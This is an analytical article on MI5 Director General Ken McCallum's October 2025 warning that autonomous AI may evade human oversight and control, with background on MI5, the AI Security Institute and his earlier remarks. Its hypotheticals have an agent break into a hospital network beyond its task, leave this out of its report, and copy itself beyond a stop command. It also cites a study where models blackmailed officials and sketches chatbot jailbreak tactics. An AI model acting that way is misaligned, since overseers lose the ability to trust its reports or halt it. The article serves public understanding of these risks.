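# MI5 Director General Ken McCallum's October 2025 warning about AI systems evading human control

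## MI5, its annual threat update and two kinds of AI risk

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, Director General of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual public speech on threats to the country at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters. Late in the speech, after discussing terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, he turned to artificial intelligence. He said that MI5 also had to examine the risks that might one day come from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (MI5, 2025).

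MI5, officially the Security Service, is an intelligence agency that protects the United Kingdom against threats to national security, which have mostly come from terrorists and foreign spies. It says it employs more than 5,000 people. Its officers gather intelligence, some of the most important of it from agents, the service's word for outsiders who secretly pass it information. MI5 staff cannot arrest anyone, so the police make the arrests, and prosecutors can often use MI5's intelligence in court. MI5 advises the government on threats but does not make policy, and ministers cannot tell it what to investigate.

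Two other British agencies do related work. MI6, officially the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers secret information overseas in support of foreign, defence and economic policy. GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) specialises in signals intelligence, which comes from communications and other electronic signals. Both work under the Foreign Secretary, while MI5 works under the Home Secretary. The split between home and abroad is not strict, since MI5 has staff around the world and a plot against a British target may well begin in another country. As a rough distinction between the two human-intelligence services, MI6 seeks out what the government needs to know about other countries, while MI5 starts with a threat to Britain and works out who is behind it.

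MI5 also does protective security, which means making targets harder to attack. Its National Protective Security Authority advises businesses and other organisations on the security of their buildings and staff. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, does similar work for computer networks.

McCallum has spent most of his working life in MI5. He has a mathematics degree from the University of Glasgow, and he spent his first ten years in the service working on terrorism related to Northern Ireland. He then held senior posts countering Islamist terrorism. MI5's *Director General* also lists a period leading the service's early cyber security work, responsibility for all counter-terrorism investigations around the 2012 London Olympics, and a secondment to the government's business department to work on digital issues. As Deputy Director General from 2017, he led the response to that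 year's terrorist attacks and to the attempted murder in 2018 of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He became Director General in April 2020. When MI5 announced his appointment, it mentioned machine learning among the technologies he wanted the service to adopt. This background suggests that he came to AI with some technical training and an interest in using it, though not as an AI researcher.

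### The annual threat update

The Director General is the only member of MI5 whose name the service makes public, so its warnings tend to reach the public through him. McCallum first addressed a group of journalists in October 2020, six months into the job. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum makes first public address* (2020), he argued that too much noise about covert threats risks "giving oxygen" to the people behind them, but that it is healthy for the head of the service to offer a balanced view of those threats from time to time.

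The annual threat update became the regular occasion for that view. Despite its name, the speech comes in most years and has no fixed date. McCallum gave the November 2022 update to an invited audience at Thames House, according to MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), and the October 2025 speech had the same setting. That audience included security correspondents, according to GB News' *Britain needs to 'defend itself robustly' against Chinese security threats*.

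McCallum delivers the annual update from a script, which MI5 publishes. Reporters may then ask questions, as they did in October 2026, when Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) drew on both the speech and his answers. The distinction matters when weighing his words, because he and presumably several colleagues had time to argue over the script, while an answer to a reporter may be whatever came to mind. The 2025 warning about autonomous AI was in the script.

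Most of each annual update is about casework. In the 2025 speech, McCallum said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage terrorist plots since the start of 2020, and that MI5 had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in a single year. He also reported a 35 per cent rise in the number of people under investigation for state threats, MI5's term for espionage, sabotage, interference and violence directed by foreign governments.

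Outsiders can check very little of this. MI5 generally neither confirms nor denies anything about its operations, and the Director General's formal annual report to the Prime Minister and the Home Secretary is secret. Some casework does become public through the courts. McCallum could point to six Bulgarians convicted in May 2025 of working for Russia, and to five men convicted in July of setting fire to an East London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He gave no figures or cases for AI systems evading control. That is not very surprising, since he was describing something that might happen, but it meant his audience had to take this part of the speech as a judgement about the future, not a report of something MI5 had found.

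### Misuse and loss of control

People who work on AI risks commonly separate misuse from loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Loss of control is when an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily correct or stop. McCallum made much the same distinction in the October 2026 update, separating "misuse of AI by human adversaries" from the potential risks "posed by AI itself", as quoted in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

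His 2025 warning concerned autonomous AI systems, meaning systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An AI agent fits this description much better than a chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next. Given a goal and access to a computer, an agent plans, runs commands, reads the results and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times before anyone looks. An autonomous system can still be under human control, as when an agent runs overnight and does exactly what its instructions asked for.

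Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer network. In one version, a foreign intelligence officer told it to. He gave the agent the hospital's address and asked for patient records, and the agent looked for out-of-date software, found a way in and copied the files. The agent did nearly all of the work, but the officer chose the target and had a reason for it, somebody paid for the computing, and the records went to the officer. An investigator can trace any of these facts back towards a person.

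MI5 already tries to trace human go-betweens back to the people directing them. In the 2025 speech, McCallum described how Russian intelligence services recruit strangers on social media, instruct them through encrypted apps and offer them cryptocurrency. He promised that MI5 would keep "following the trails back to those giving the orders". An AI agent acting on someone's instructions is, for this purpose, another go-between. Nobody can frighten it with prison or persuade it to change sides, but MI5 can still look for the person giving the orders.

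Now suppose that nobody ordered the break-in. A software company has asked an agent to repair a fault in its billing program. The agent needs a file that it does not have. The hospital, a customer of the company, holds a copy, and the agent gets in using a working password from an old message. To the hospital, the intrusion may look much as it did before. Investigators trace it to the company, where they find a baffled engineer whose instructions mention only the billing program. The engineer did not want the break-in, so there is no hostile motive or foreign paymaster to uncover, and no accomplice whom MI5 could recruit as an informant.

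That is why the break-in that nobody ordered may have no culprit, though it could have one. The engineer could have been careless in giving the agent so much access, and a court might hold the company liable, but that would be blame for an accident, and investigating accidents is not MI5's main job. Alternatively, an outsider might have planted an instruction in a document that the agent read, in which case a hostile person was involved and the case was misuse from the start.

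The unordered break-in does not quite meet the definition of loss of control. If the engineer sees an alert and halts the agent within a minute, he has readily corrected it, and the break-in was a worrying fault. It becomes loss of control if he cannot halt the agent, or if the agent has copied itself to machines he cannot reach. Plenty of unauthorised behaviour by AI systems will fall short of this definition, and is more evidence that loss of control could happen than an instance of it.

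The two kinds of risk can also overlap. Somebody could order an agent to spread from one network to the next and then find that he can't call it back, so that misuse turns into loss of control. In the first hours of a case, an investigator may not know which kind it is. McCallum described a similar difficulty with human violence in the 2025 speech, saying that straight after an appalling attack it can be hard to tell whether a terrorist group or a foreign state was involved, or whether the attacker acted on a private grievance. An AI agent would add the possibility that nobody intended the attack.

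MI5 tells the public that it investigates only "individuals whose activities relate to threats to the UK's national security". It is hard to see how the billing agent fits that description. Protective security applies much more easily, because a hospital that had changed the old password would have closed that route whether or not anyone had sent the agent.

### Oversight and control

McCallum spoke of systems that evade "oversight and control". Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, and control is their ability to correct or stop it. A system can evade either one while remaining subject to the other.

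The billing agent described earlier might produce a forty-thousand-line record of its actions, which nobody reads, and leave the break-in out of the short summary it gives the engineer. He could still stop the agent with one command, but he doesn't, because as far as he knows the repair is going well. The agent has escaped oversight, although the engineer can still control it, at least in theory.

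Or the engineer might keep oversight but lose control. He watches the agent copy itself to machines that the company does not own, but his stop command reaches only the original.

The unread record may be a more serious problem in practice than the copying agent, though it is less alarming. People do not try to stop what they have not noticed, and the longer an agent runs unwatched, the more chances it has to end up somewhere a stop command does not reach. A loss of oversight can therefore lead to a loss of control, but the two are distinct, and control can also fail while oversight still works.

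### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, is more responsible than MI5 for checking whether they could behave in such ways. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, renamed it in February 2025 to reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI helping people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

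Some people saw the new name as a change of direction. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, recalled that the institute's founding aims had covered both AI-assisted weapons and the possibility of humanity losing control of an AI system. Kyle's examples, all cases of misuse, lend this reading some support. But in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work "won't change".

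Ten days later, Kyle was more specific in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). It cited an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. Loss of control therefore remained part of the institute's stated purpose under its new name. Kyle placed it among "the risks of tomorrow", roughly as McCallum did eight months later.

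## The October 2025 passage, sentence by sentence

After discussing terrorism and hostile states, McCallum told businesses and public figures where to get advice on protecting themselves. He then introduced AI with the words "There is one last risk I can't ignore." After the passage on AI, he spoke about MI5's recent troubles in the courts and finished by thanking his staff.

MI5's published text of the speech is about 2,750 words long. Of these, 293 words, or about 11 per cent, are about AI, including all McCallum's remarks on its use by terrorists and by MI5. The part on AI that might escape human control starts at "But in 2025" and is 133 words long, just under 5 per cent of the speech, which takes about a minute to read aloud. Counting from the previous sentence, a remark about MI5's human adversaries, makes it 150 words, or 5.5 per cent.

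The passage is short, but McCallum used only about 180 words on Iran, covering the plots in Britain, a series of antisemitic attacks in Australia and a failed assassination attempt in the Netherlands. Word counts are a poor guide to priorities, though. He used just 28 words on the misuse of AI by terrorists and states, which he described as already happening. An unfamiliar danger takes longer to introduce. He alluded to the subject again in his closing remarks, where he said that MI5 manages to "anticipate the next generation of threats and risks".

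McCallum chose his nouns fairly carefully. He called terrorists and hostile states "threats" throughout, but described autonomous AI only as a source of "risks". He used both words when he said that MI5 had to look at future risks while contending with "today's threats". Others soon merged the two terms. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, wrote that he had included loss of control as "a potential future threat", which is slightly stronger than what he said.

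### Misuse, and MI5's own use of AI

McCallum began the passage with people's use of AI. "Would-be terrorists already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance, he said, and state actors "exploit AI to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks". Both sentences are in the present tense, but "try" qualifies the first, since he did not say that any terrorist had got something useful from AI. He said without any such qualification that states are manipulating elections with AI now. That is a large claim, and he did not name a state or an election or say whether the manipulation had worked.

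So MI5 used the plain tense without giving evidence, but the tense did convey that it was describing things it could have observed. For example, an officer might find a suspect's questions to a chatbot on his laptop. No one can collect such evidence about a system that does not exist yet.

He then used 87 words, three times as many as on misuse, to describe what AI does for MI5. In his two examples, software looks through images that MI5 has collected to find the one with a gun in it, and searches suspects' messages for "a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot". In both cases, an officer gives the software the material and tells it what to look for. As McCallum described them, neither tool carries out a long series of steps on its own, so he can use them and still consistently worry about systems that do. He said that his teams use AI "ethically and responsibly" but did not say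 who checks the results or how often the software misses something.

### The "next frontier" sentence

McCallum introduced autonomous AI with some wordplay. He said MI5 has spent over a century out-innovating its "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", and in the next sentence he described AI systems as "non-human". The adjective adds no information about the systems, but it links them to MI5's adversaries without quite calling them adversaries.

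In the next sentence, the one people remember, McCallum said that MI5 and its partners "also need to scope out the next frontier", which he defined as "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He hedged four times in that sentence, each time avoiding a different claim.

To scope out a job is to find out how big it is before starting. McCallum was therefore claiming that MI5 needs to learn the size of the problem, not that it had measured it, let alone begun to counter it.

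"Potential" is the oddest of the hedges. A risk is something that might happen, so a potential risk is something that might turn out to be a risk. Read strictly, McCallum did not assert that the risk exists, though officials often use the phrase and he may not have intended the distinction.

The word "future" is clearer. McCallum was not claiming that any AI system had escaped control by October 2025. He also gave no timeframe, and his wording fits two years as well as thirty.

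The remaining word, "may", could mean anything from a one-in-a-million chance to near certainty. The UK Government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* sets out a Probability Yardstick of seven terms for intelligence analysts, each with its own range of percentages. A "remote chance" is anything up to about 5 per cent, a "realistic possibility" is about 40 to just under 50, and "likely" is about 55 to 75. The Yardstick is partly meant to stop analysts from writing that something "might happen", which sounds like a judgement but doesn't tell the reader how likely the event is. The analytical standards of PHIA, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, require analysts to use the Yardstick and to explain any other wording for probability. An analyst who wrote only that AI systems "may evade" control would not meet those standards.

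McCallum was giving a speech, not writing an assessment, so he broke no rule. The five levels in MI5's *Terrorism threat levels* are all statements of likelihood, from "low", when an attack is highly unlikely, to "critical", when one is highly likely in the near future. MI5 can base them on decades of attacks and foiled plots. It had no comparable record of AI systems evading control, and a percentage would have looked more scientific than it was. Still, a 2023 lecture on MI5's website describes the service as making "difficult decisions based on probabilities" without certain knowledge. McCallum could have told his audience a good deal, without pretending to any precision, by saying "remote chance" or using a term for a higher likelihood.

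In the same sentence, McCallum states without a hedge that MI5 "need[s] to" look into the matter in 2025. Throughout the passage he qualifies the danger heavily and the duty hardly at all. The two are consistent, just as a householder can believe that his kitchen will probably never catch fire and still believe that he must buy an extinguisher this week. But the passage will seem timid to a reader who notices only the hedges, and alarming to one who notices only the verbs of duty.

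### Hollywood, optimism and intent

McCallum then said he would choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scare-mongering", and added, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios."

McCallum declined to forecast certain scenarios, which is weaker than ruling them out, and he did not say which ones he had in mind. Holden (2025), reporting the speech for Reuters, supplied the example of "Terminator", the film series in which an AI system becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity. If McCallum meant something like that, his disclaimer removed very little of what he had just described, since a system can evade control without trying to wipe out humanity. But a machine that nobody can switch off is also a film plot, and it is close to a system that evades "human oversight and control". His listeners therefore could not tell how dramatic a scenario had to be before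 the disclaimer covered it.

He then called himself "on the whole, a tech optimist" and said he sees AI bringing real benefits. This gives the warning some extra credibility, because people tend to listen more closely to a worried enthusiast than to a worried pessimist, and that is presumably why he said it. It has no bearing on whether AI systems will evade control. The promise to be careful, the line about Hollywood and the statement of optimism together take up 34 words, a quarter of everything he said about autonomous AI.

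After the reassurance, he gave his only reason for acting early, which was that AI capabilities "continue to power ahead". He said that, given this, "you would expect organisations like MI5", GCHQ and the AI Security Institute "to be thinking deeply, today". The phrase "you would expect" presents a decision by MI5's leaders as something any sensible person would already have assumed. It is also hard to object to, because he asked the audience to expect only that these organisations were thinking.

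The thinking was about what "Defending the Realm might need to look like in the years ahead". "Might" is a further hedge, here about MI5's own work. McCallum did not say that the work would have to change, let alone that MI5 would need more staff, new powers or a different law.

McCallum named the three organisations together without saying what each one does. The AI Security Institute, the only one he gave an adjective ("ground-breaking"), was doing much more than thinking. According to the House of Lords Library, one of its teams designs and tests methods to prevent AI systems from undermining human control. In one such method, an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour for people to examine. Another team funds research on making systems follow human intentions. McCallum could have mentioned this work in one sentence as proof that the state was taking the problem seriously.

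The best-known line of the passage, "Artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm," comes almost at the end. Security speeches often refer to people who mean us harm. In the 2020 address that MI5 published, McCallum called terrorists and hostile states "those who mean us harm". The inverted commas around "mean" signal doubt that the verb applies to software at all.

"May never" is a hedge, so the line is less comforting than it may first appear. McCallum left open whether AI will ever mean harm, and his next sentence shows why he could: "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm." If AI can cause harm whether or not it means to, MI5 does not have to settle whether a machine can have intentions. "Reckless" is the harshest word in the passage. The only other people he called reckless that day were those who agree to become pawns of Iran.

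He concluded, "We're on the case," which is surprisingly casual after so much careful wording. The phrase implies that a case already exists, whereas McCallum had said that MI5 needed to find out whether there was one and how big it might be. He didn't say how many people were working on it or when they had started.

### Published, spoken and reported wording

Some news reports of the passage differ from the text MI5 published. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025), a Press Association story, quotes McCallum warning of the "risks" of hype, where MI5's text has "risk", and joins that sentence to the one about Hollywood with a colon. LBC (2025) ran the story with the same plural and colon, so the changes came from the agency, not from The Independent.

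Those differences are trivial, but two others matter a little more. The agency quoted McCallum as saying that AI may never "'mean' to cause us harm". The sense is nearly the same, but the wording no longer echoes the stock phrase about people who mean us harm, so the inverted commas lose some of their point. The agency also left out "We're on the case". This is curious, because its story opens by reporting that British spies "have begun work on tackling" the risk from "rogue" AI, and the omitted line is the best support for "begun work". "Rogue" and "tackling" are the agency's words, and "tackling" goes further than scoping out a problem or thinking deeply about it.

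Holden's quotations match MI5's text, but he shortened them. One cut removed the reference to the tech optimist, and another removed GCHQ and the AI Security Institute, which made MI5 appear to be considering the problem alone. Paton Walsh (2025), in *'A new era'*, a report for CNN, made a more consequential cut. He quoted the lines about Hollywood and about meaning harm, but left out the "next frontier" sentence that they qualify. The Hollywood line appeared shortly after a quotation about terrorists using AI for propaganda and weapons research, so readers could easily have thought McCallum was declining to exaggerate the terrorist threat.

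McCallum's exact spoken words are uncertain. Both Paton Walsh and GB News quote him as saying that his teams were "currently running" near-record volumes of investigations, but "currently" is not in MI5's text. Paton Walsh also has state threats "increasing" where MI5 has them "escalating". McCallum may have departed from his script, or the reporters may have had an earlier draft. The inverted commas around "mean" suggest they had a draft, because Holden, Paton Walsh and the Press Association all printed them and an audience cannot hear punctuation, although a speaker can stress a word. In the disputed line, Holden and Paton Walsh match MI5's wording and the Press Association does not, so McCallum probably said "mean us harm". Only a recording would settle the wording, which does not affect his argument.

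### What McCallum left out

The contrast with misuse shows how little he committed himself to.

| | Misuse by people | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what | Would-be terrorists, state actors | AI systems, none named |
| Verb | "try", "exploit" | "may evade" |
| When | "already" | "future", "the years ahead" |
| How | Propaganda, weapons research, reconnaissance, elections, cyber attacks | Not stated |
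| Likelihood | Already happening | Not stated |
| Incident or figure | None | None |

The missing mechanism is the most important blank in the right-hand column. The international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, as summarised by the House of Lords Library, describes two broad routes to loss of control. On the passive route, people stop supervising the system properly. Its decisions may be too fast or opaque to follow, people may trust it too much, or their employer may have cut supervision to save time in a race with a competitor. On the active route, the system itself undermines control. Somebody may have built it to be hard to stop, or it may be misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended. A misaligned system may deceive people or hide what it can do.

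McCallum's verb, "evade", suggests a system that actively escapes control, since one that people have stopped watching has not evaded anyone. He may not have chosen it with that in mind, but the difference has practical consequences. If the danger is inattention, much of the remedy lies with the companies and public bodies that use AI, and consists of things like staffing and procedure. If the danger is a system that hides from its operators, they need ways to detect and contain it. If somebody has deliberately built an AI system that its victims cannot stop, there is a culprit, and MI5 is used to dealing with those. His words fit all three possibilities. He was more specific a year later, when he spoke of "the alignment problem", as LBC reported.

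A House of Lords Library briefing, produced shortly afterwards for a debate in January 2026, suggests that McCallum had no real incident to mention. It reported that experts agreed AI systems were not yet capable of undermining human control. There were experimental results he could have used, however. The briefing cites *Agentic misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who gave AI models harmless business goals in a made-up company and put them under pressure. Some of the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. A speaker trying to frighten his audience would surely have mentioned the blackmail. McCallum did not, which gives some support to his claim to be choosing his words carefully.

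Finally, he made no requests about AI. His silence on AI legislation fits what he had said about China earlier in the speech, that policy choices "are for government, informed by expert security advice". But MI5's deference to ministers does not fully explain why he asked for nothing, because he did make requests on other subjects. He urged organisations to take up MI5's protective security advice, and he wanted a new centre for young people at risk of extremism to expand. He could have backed modest proposals on AI without telling ministers what law to pass. In July 2025, for example, government-commissioned work by the research organisation RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. He might have been expected to have a view on this, since detecting threats is central to MI5's work.

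McCallum could have filled some of these gaps when he took questions. Paton Walsh quotes his answers about Russia and other hostile states, but he, Holden and the Press Association quote none about AI.

### The argument

For all its caution, the passage does contain an argument, and a short one:

1. AI capabilities are rising quickly.
2. AI could cause harm without intending to.
3. It is reckless to ignore a possible serious harm.
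4. So MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking about it now.

The word "serious" is a charitable addition. McCallum said only "harm", and it is not reckless to ignore a paper cut.

The claim that harm does not require intent is the easiest of these to defend, and the British government already plans on that basis. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* separates malicious risks, such as terrorism, from non-malicious ones, such as storms and accidents. For a malicious risk, officials weigh what an attacker wants to do against what he is able to do. For a non-malicious risk, they estimate the likelihood of a reasonable worst case over five years, using data, modelling and expert opinion. An AI system that escaped control would be hard to place in either group. It might evade the people trying to stop it, as an attacker would, but nobody could say whether it wanted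 anything. If officials treated it as an accident, they would have hardly any data to put in the model. These problems make the risk harder to measure, but the system could still cause harm without intending to.

The claim about rising capabilities is also true, but the argument depends on whether the particular abilities that would help a system evade control are growing too. An AI system can get much better at writing software or summarising documents without getting any better at escaping its operators. McCallum did not say that these particular abilities were growing, but there is some evidence that they are. According to the House of Lords Library, Bengio's report of January 2025 found that some systems were beginning to show "rudimentary versions" of abilities that could undermine oversight. Two months after the speech, the AI Security Institute wrote that some of the capabilities a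 model would need to evade control "are improving". Neither finding shows that a system would use such abilities, and the Library records that experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk.

The obvious objection to the claim about recklessness is that almost anything could cause serious harm. One could equally say that aliens may never mean us harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore their potential to cause it. If McCallum's two closing sentences were enough to justify MI5's attention, MI5 would have to attend to every danger anyone can imagine.

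The complaint is fair if those two sentences are read alone, but McCallum's best answer is that they were part of a longer passage. A danger is worth some thought, and not merely imaginable, when there is evidence that it could come about by steps that have already started. There is some evidence of this kind for AI. Companies are building more capable systems every few months, and researchers have seen early versions of the worrying behaviour in tests. There is no comparable evidence for aliens. However, nearly all of the evidence about AI comes from outside the speech. The passage itself offers only the clause about capabilities powering ahead.

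The government also draws this line formally. A paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes how officials decide what enters the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's assessment of serious risks to the country. There must be a "credible possibility" of the event within two years. In general this means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, although another kind of credible evidence can also qualify. That threshold is very low, but the aliens still don't meet it because there is no evidence for them.

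Whether AI systems evading control would have met the threshold in October 2025 is harder to say. Anyone confident that they fell below it would have had to put the chance of a serious case in the following year at less than 0.001 per cent, a bold claim when the experts disagree. But expert disagreement is not in itself evidence of a 1 in 100,000 chance, and McCallum gave no estimate to compare with the threshold. He was also talking about "the years ahead", which may lie entirely beyond a two-year window. If so, the formal assessment would not cover the danger until it was close, and somebody would need to consider it by other means before then. That is a decent argument for what he said MI5 was doing, though he did not make it himself.

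McCallum's position is also easier to defend because he asked only for some thinking about the risk. That requires much less evidence than a ban or a new police power would, and a critic who accepts that AI might one day be hard to control will struggle to explain why the security agencies should not think about it. But MI5 was running near-record volumes of terrorism investigations that autumn, and work on AI would take officers' time away from other threats, such as Iranian plots. McCallum's reasoning supports assigning somebody to the subject, but it doesn't establish whether that should be one analyst or a hundred.

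## What McCallum had said about AI in 2023 and 2024

By October 2025 McCallum had been talking about AI in public for more than two years, mostly as something MI5 used or as something other people might steal or abuse. He had discussed it in a university lecture, at a summit for technology companies and in an annual threat update. None of the published texts from those occasions mentions an AI system escaping human control.

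### Glasgow, June 2023

On 1 June 2023 McCallum gave the Bowman lecture at the University of Glasgow, an annual event on how the mathematical sciences can help with public problems. He spoke about how MI5 uses mathematics, and his first two examples were AI tools.

MI5 uses AI to turn speech into text. When McCallum joined the service in the 1990s, hundreds of people wearing headphones turned recordings into usable information. By 2023 MI5 wanted software to do as much of this work as possible, so that analysts could spend their time on what the recordings meant. Commercial products often did not work well enough, because MI5 makes many of its recordings in difficult conditions. Its data scientists therefore built and trained their own machine learning models, which are programs that learn from examples, and kept improving them with feedback from real use.

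The other tool searches images for violence. An officer assessing a prolific contributor to extreme right-wing forums may want to know whether he also watches beheading videos, but does not need to see the sport he watches. Software can pick out only the violent material, which saves time and reduces the intrusion into the man's privacy.

McCallum then said that MI5 "needs to be resistant to hype", but that even MI5 agreed that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were changing the world. He was talking in Glasgow about exaggerated claims of AI's importance, and more or less agreed with the enthusiasts, whereas in 2025 he used the word to distance himself from exaggerated claims of its danger. Both times, he mentioned hype just before saying something that a sceptic might call hype.

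McCallum acknowledged that AI had hazards. He wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to keep questioning the accuracy and fairness of their models, and lawyers, behavioural scientists and users to help ensure that the models were deployed in ways that were "proportionate, ethical and safe". "Safe" is a broad word, but the hazards he spelled out arise when someone acts on a model's wrong or unfair answer. If the speech-to-text software transcribed an innocent remark about a wedding as a threat because the accent was unfamiliar, the consequences for the speaker could be very serious. But the software would still be doing the job its operators gave it, though badly, and they could switch it off at any time.

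McCallum also used the word "oversight" in Glasgow, where he meant outside supervision of MI5. He described the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose team inspects what the service does with its data, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints. In 2025 he used the word first for human supervision of AI systems and then, within a couple of minutes, for the courts' supervision of MI5.

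McCallum also spoke in the lecture about AI as a target for theft. He told the academics in the audience that hostile states would be interested in them if they worked on AI, quantum computing or biotechnology. Those states might approach them with a flattering conference invitation or a donation that came with conditions. He said MI5 was seeing such cases "week by week".

McCallum kept these remarks fairly brief, saying that AI was "really a subject for another lecture" and that other people could speak about it with more authority. He had been invited to talk about mathematics and left out most of what could be said about AI, so his not mentioning loss of control in Glasgow is weak evidence of what he thought about it.

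### Stanford, October 2023

Four and a half months later, on 17 October 2023, McCallum appeared on stage at Stanford University with the heads of the domestic intelligence services of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Together with Britain, these countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023), an account from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), says that the five had never appeared together in public and that they wanted to encourage businesses to protect their innovation.

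The Five Eyes intelligence chiefs worried mainly about theft, above all by China. They reported a "sharp rise" in attempts by hostile states to steal intellectual property, according to The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage* (2023), and presented five security principles for companies to adopt. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *FBI and security leaders from 5 countries hold historic tech meeting*, McCallum called the stakes in emerging technologies "incredibly high" and named AI as one of them. In that statement, he was concerned about which countries would lead in the technology.

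The discussion on stage moved from theft to misuse. Condoleezza Rice, a former US Secretary of State, chaired it and asked what adversaries most wanted to get hold of, according to the transcript from the Hoover Institution (2023), the research centre that hosted the event. Christopher Wray, then Director of the FBI, listed AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, robotics and "autonomy". Autonomous systems were thus discussed as something a hostile state might acquire.

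Wray then described AI as an amplifier that was already making second-rate criminals and hackers competent. McCallum was more guarded, saying he did not want to give "good ideas to bad people". He then said there was real concern that AI would give both sophisticated and unsophisticated adversaries "new access to dangerous knowledge", perhaps sooner than people expected. He did not say what the knowledge was, though Rice had just mentioned engineered pandemics.

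He then returned to MI5's own tools, repeating the Glasgow example with translation added. He said the service plants tiny microphones and ends up with thousands of hours of recordings, so it uses AI to translate them and find possible clues.

Some of McCallum's remarks at the summit are not in the Hoover transcript, so he presumably made them to reporters. He said that deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI, could cause "confusion and dissension and chaos", as quoted in Counter Terror Business' *MI5 chief warns of emerging AI threat at Five Eyes Summit*. The technology had become much more sophisticated, and he thought people outside hostile intelligence services might also use it to influence public opinion.

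He also considered the possibility that terrorists would get round the safeguards on chatbots. AI companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. McCallum thought it would be unwise to rely on such controls "remaining impregnable".

### Two meanings of "control"

McCallum's 2023 remark about impregnable controls concerned controls that restrain the people using AI. It was not an early version of his 2025 warning, which was about restraining the AI systems themselves, although both deal with controls that might fail.

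A man whose chatbot refuses to tell him how to make a bomb might still get the instructions by saying he is writing a novel, or by splitting his request into a dozen innocent-looking questions. The safeguard meant to restrain him has failed, but the chatbot is doing what he wants and would stop partway through if he told it to. The 2025 warning concerns a loss of human control, in which the system carries on regardless of what people want.

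A chatbot with no safeguards could be completely under its user's control, which would make it useful to a terrorist. A system that nobody could control might be of little use to him, because he couldn't rely on it to attack the right people or spare his own side. To prevent misuse, a company can refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are and report suspicious ones to the police, but these precautions wouldn't help an engineer whose own agent has stopped responding to him.

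The two are connected, however, because a safeguard is also the company's attempt to control its own model. When the model answered a request that the company wanted it to refuse, it in that sense escaped the company's control, even though it did what the user asked. If developers can't reliably get a chatbot to refuse to help a bomb-maker, there is little reason to trust them to get a much more capable agent to stop when told.

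This worry is reasonable, because both tasks depend partly on training a model to behave well in situations its trainers did not foresee. But it doesn't fully support the 2025 warning. The chatbot's safeguard failed because a person worked hard to defeat it, whereas an agent could evade control without anyone's help. People can also stop an agent in ways that don't depend on its training, such as cutting off its computing power, if it is still running somewhere they can reach. Weak safeguards are therefore some evidence that developers can't reliably shape a model's behaviour, but very little evidence that a model would resist being switched off.

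McCallum does not seem to have made this connection in 2023. LBC reported that in October 2026 he still mentioned failing "guardrails" only when discussing terrorists.

### London, October 2024

McCallum's annual threat update of 8 October 2024 is the closest comparison with the 2025 speech, because he gave it in the same role and to much the same audience. He spoke at the Counter Terrorism Operations Centre in London. The full text, published by MI5 as *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update* (2024), contains one sentence about AI: "We use AI, lawfully and ethically, to detect threat amongst an avalanche of information."

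McCallum named no AI risk in the speech. His sentence about AI follows advice to technology companies and universities on protecting their work, and his point was that MI5 also benefits from the technology it helps to protect. He also mentioned cloud computing and techniques for working with private companies without sharing more data than necessary. He had explained the purpose of these techniques in Glasgow. MI5 knows about thousands of people of concern, and a company may hold records of payments or travel. Both want to find the names that appear in both sets of data without handing over the rest. *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, also mentions AI only as MI5's tool, although techUK might be expected to pick up any warning about it.

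McCallum had plenty of chances to say more about AI. He discussed the propaganda that draws teenagers into extremism, and he expected Russia to rely more on cyber operations now that Europe had expelled so many of its spies. He also said that online hatred and disinformation had contributed to threats against election candidates and to the disorder that followed the killing of three girls in Southport that summer. A year earlier he had voiced concern about deepfakes and public opinion. Britain had since held a general election, but he did not say whether deepfakes had played any part in it.

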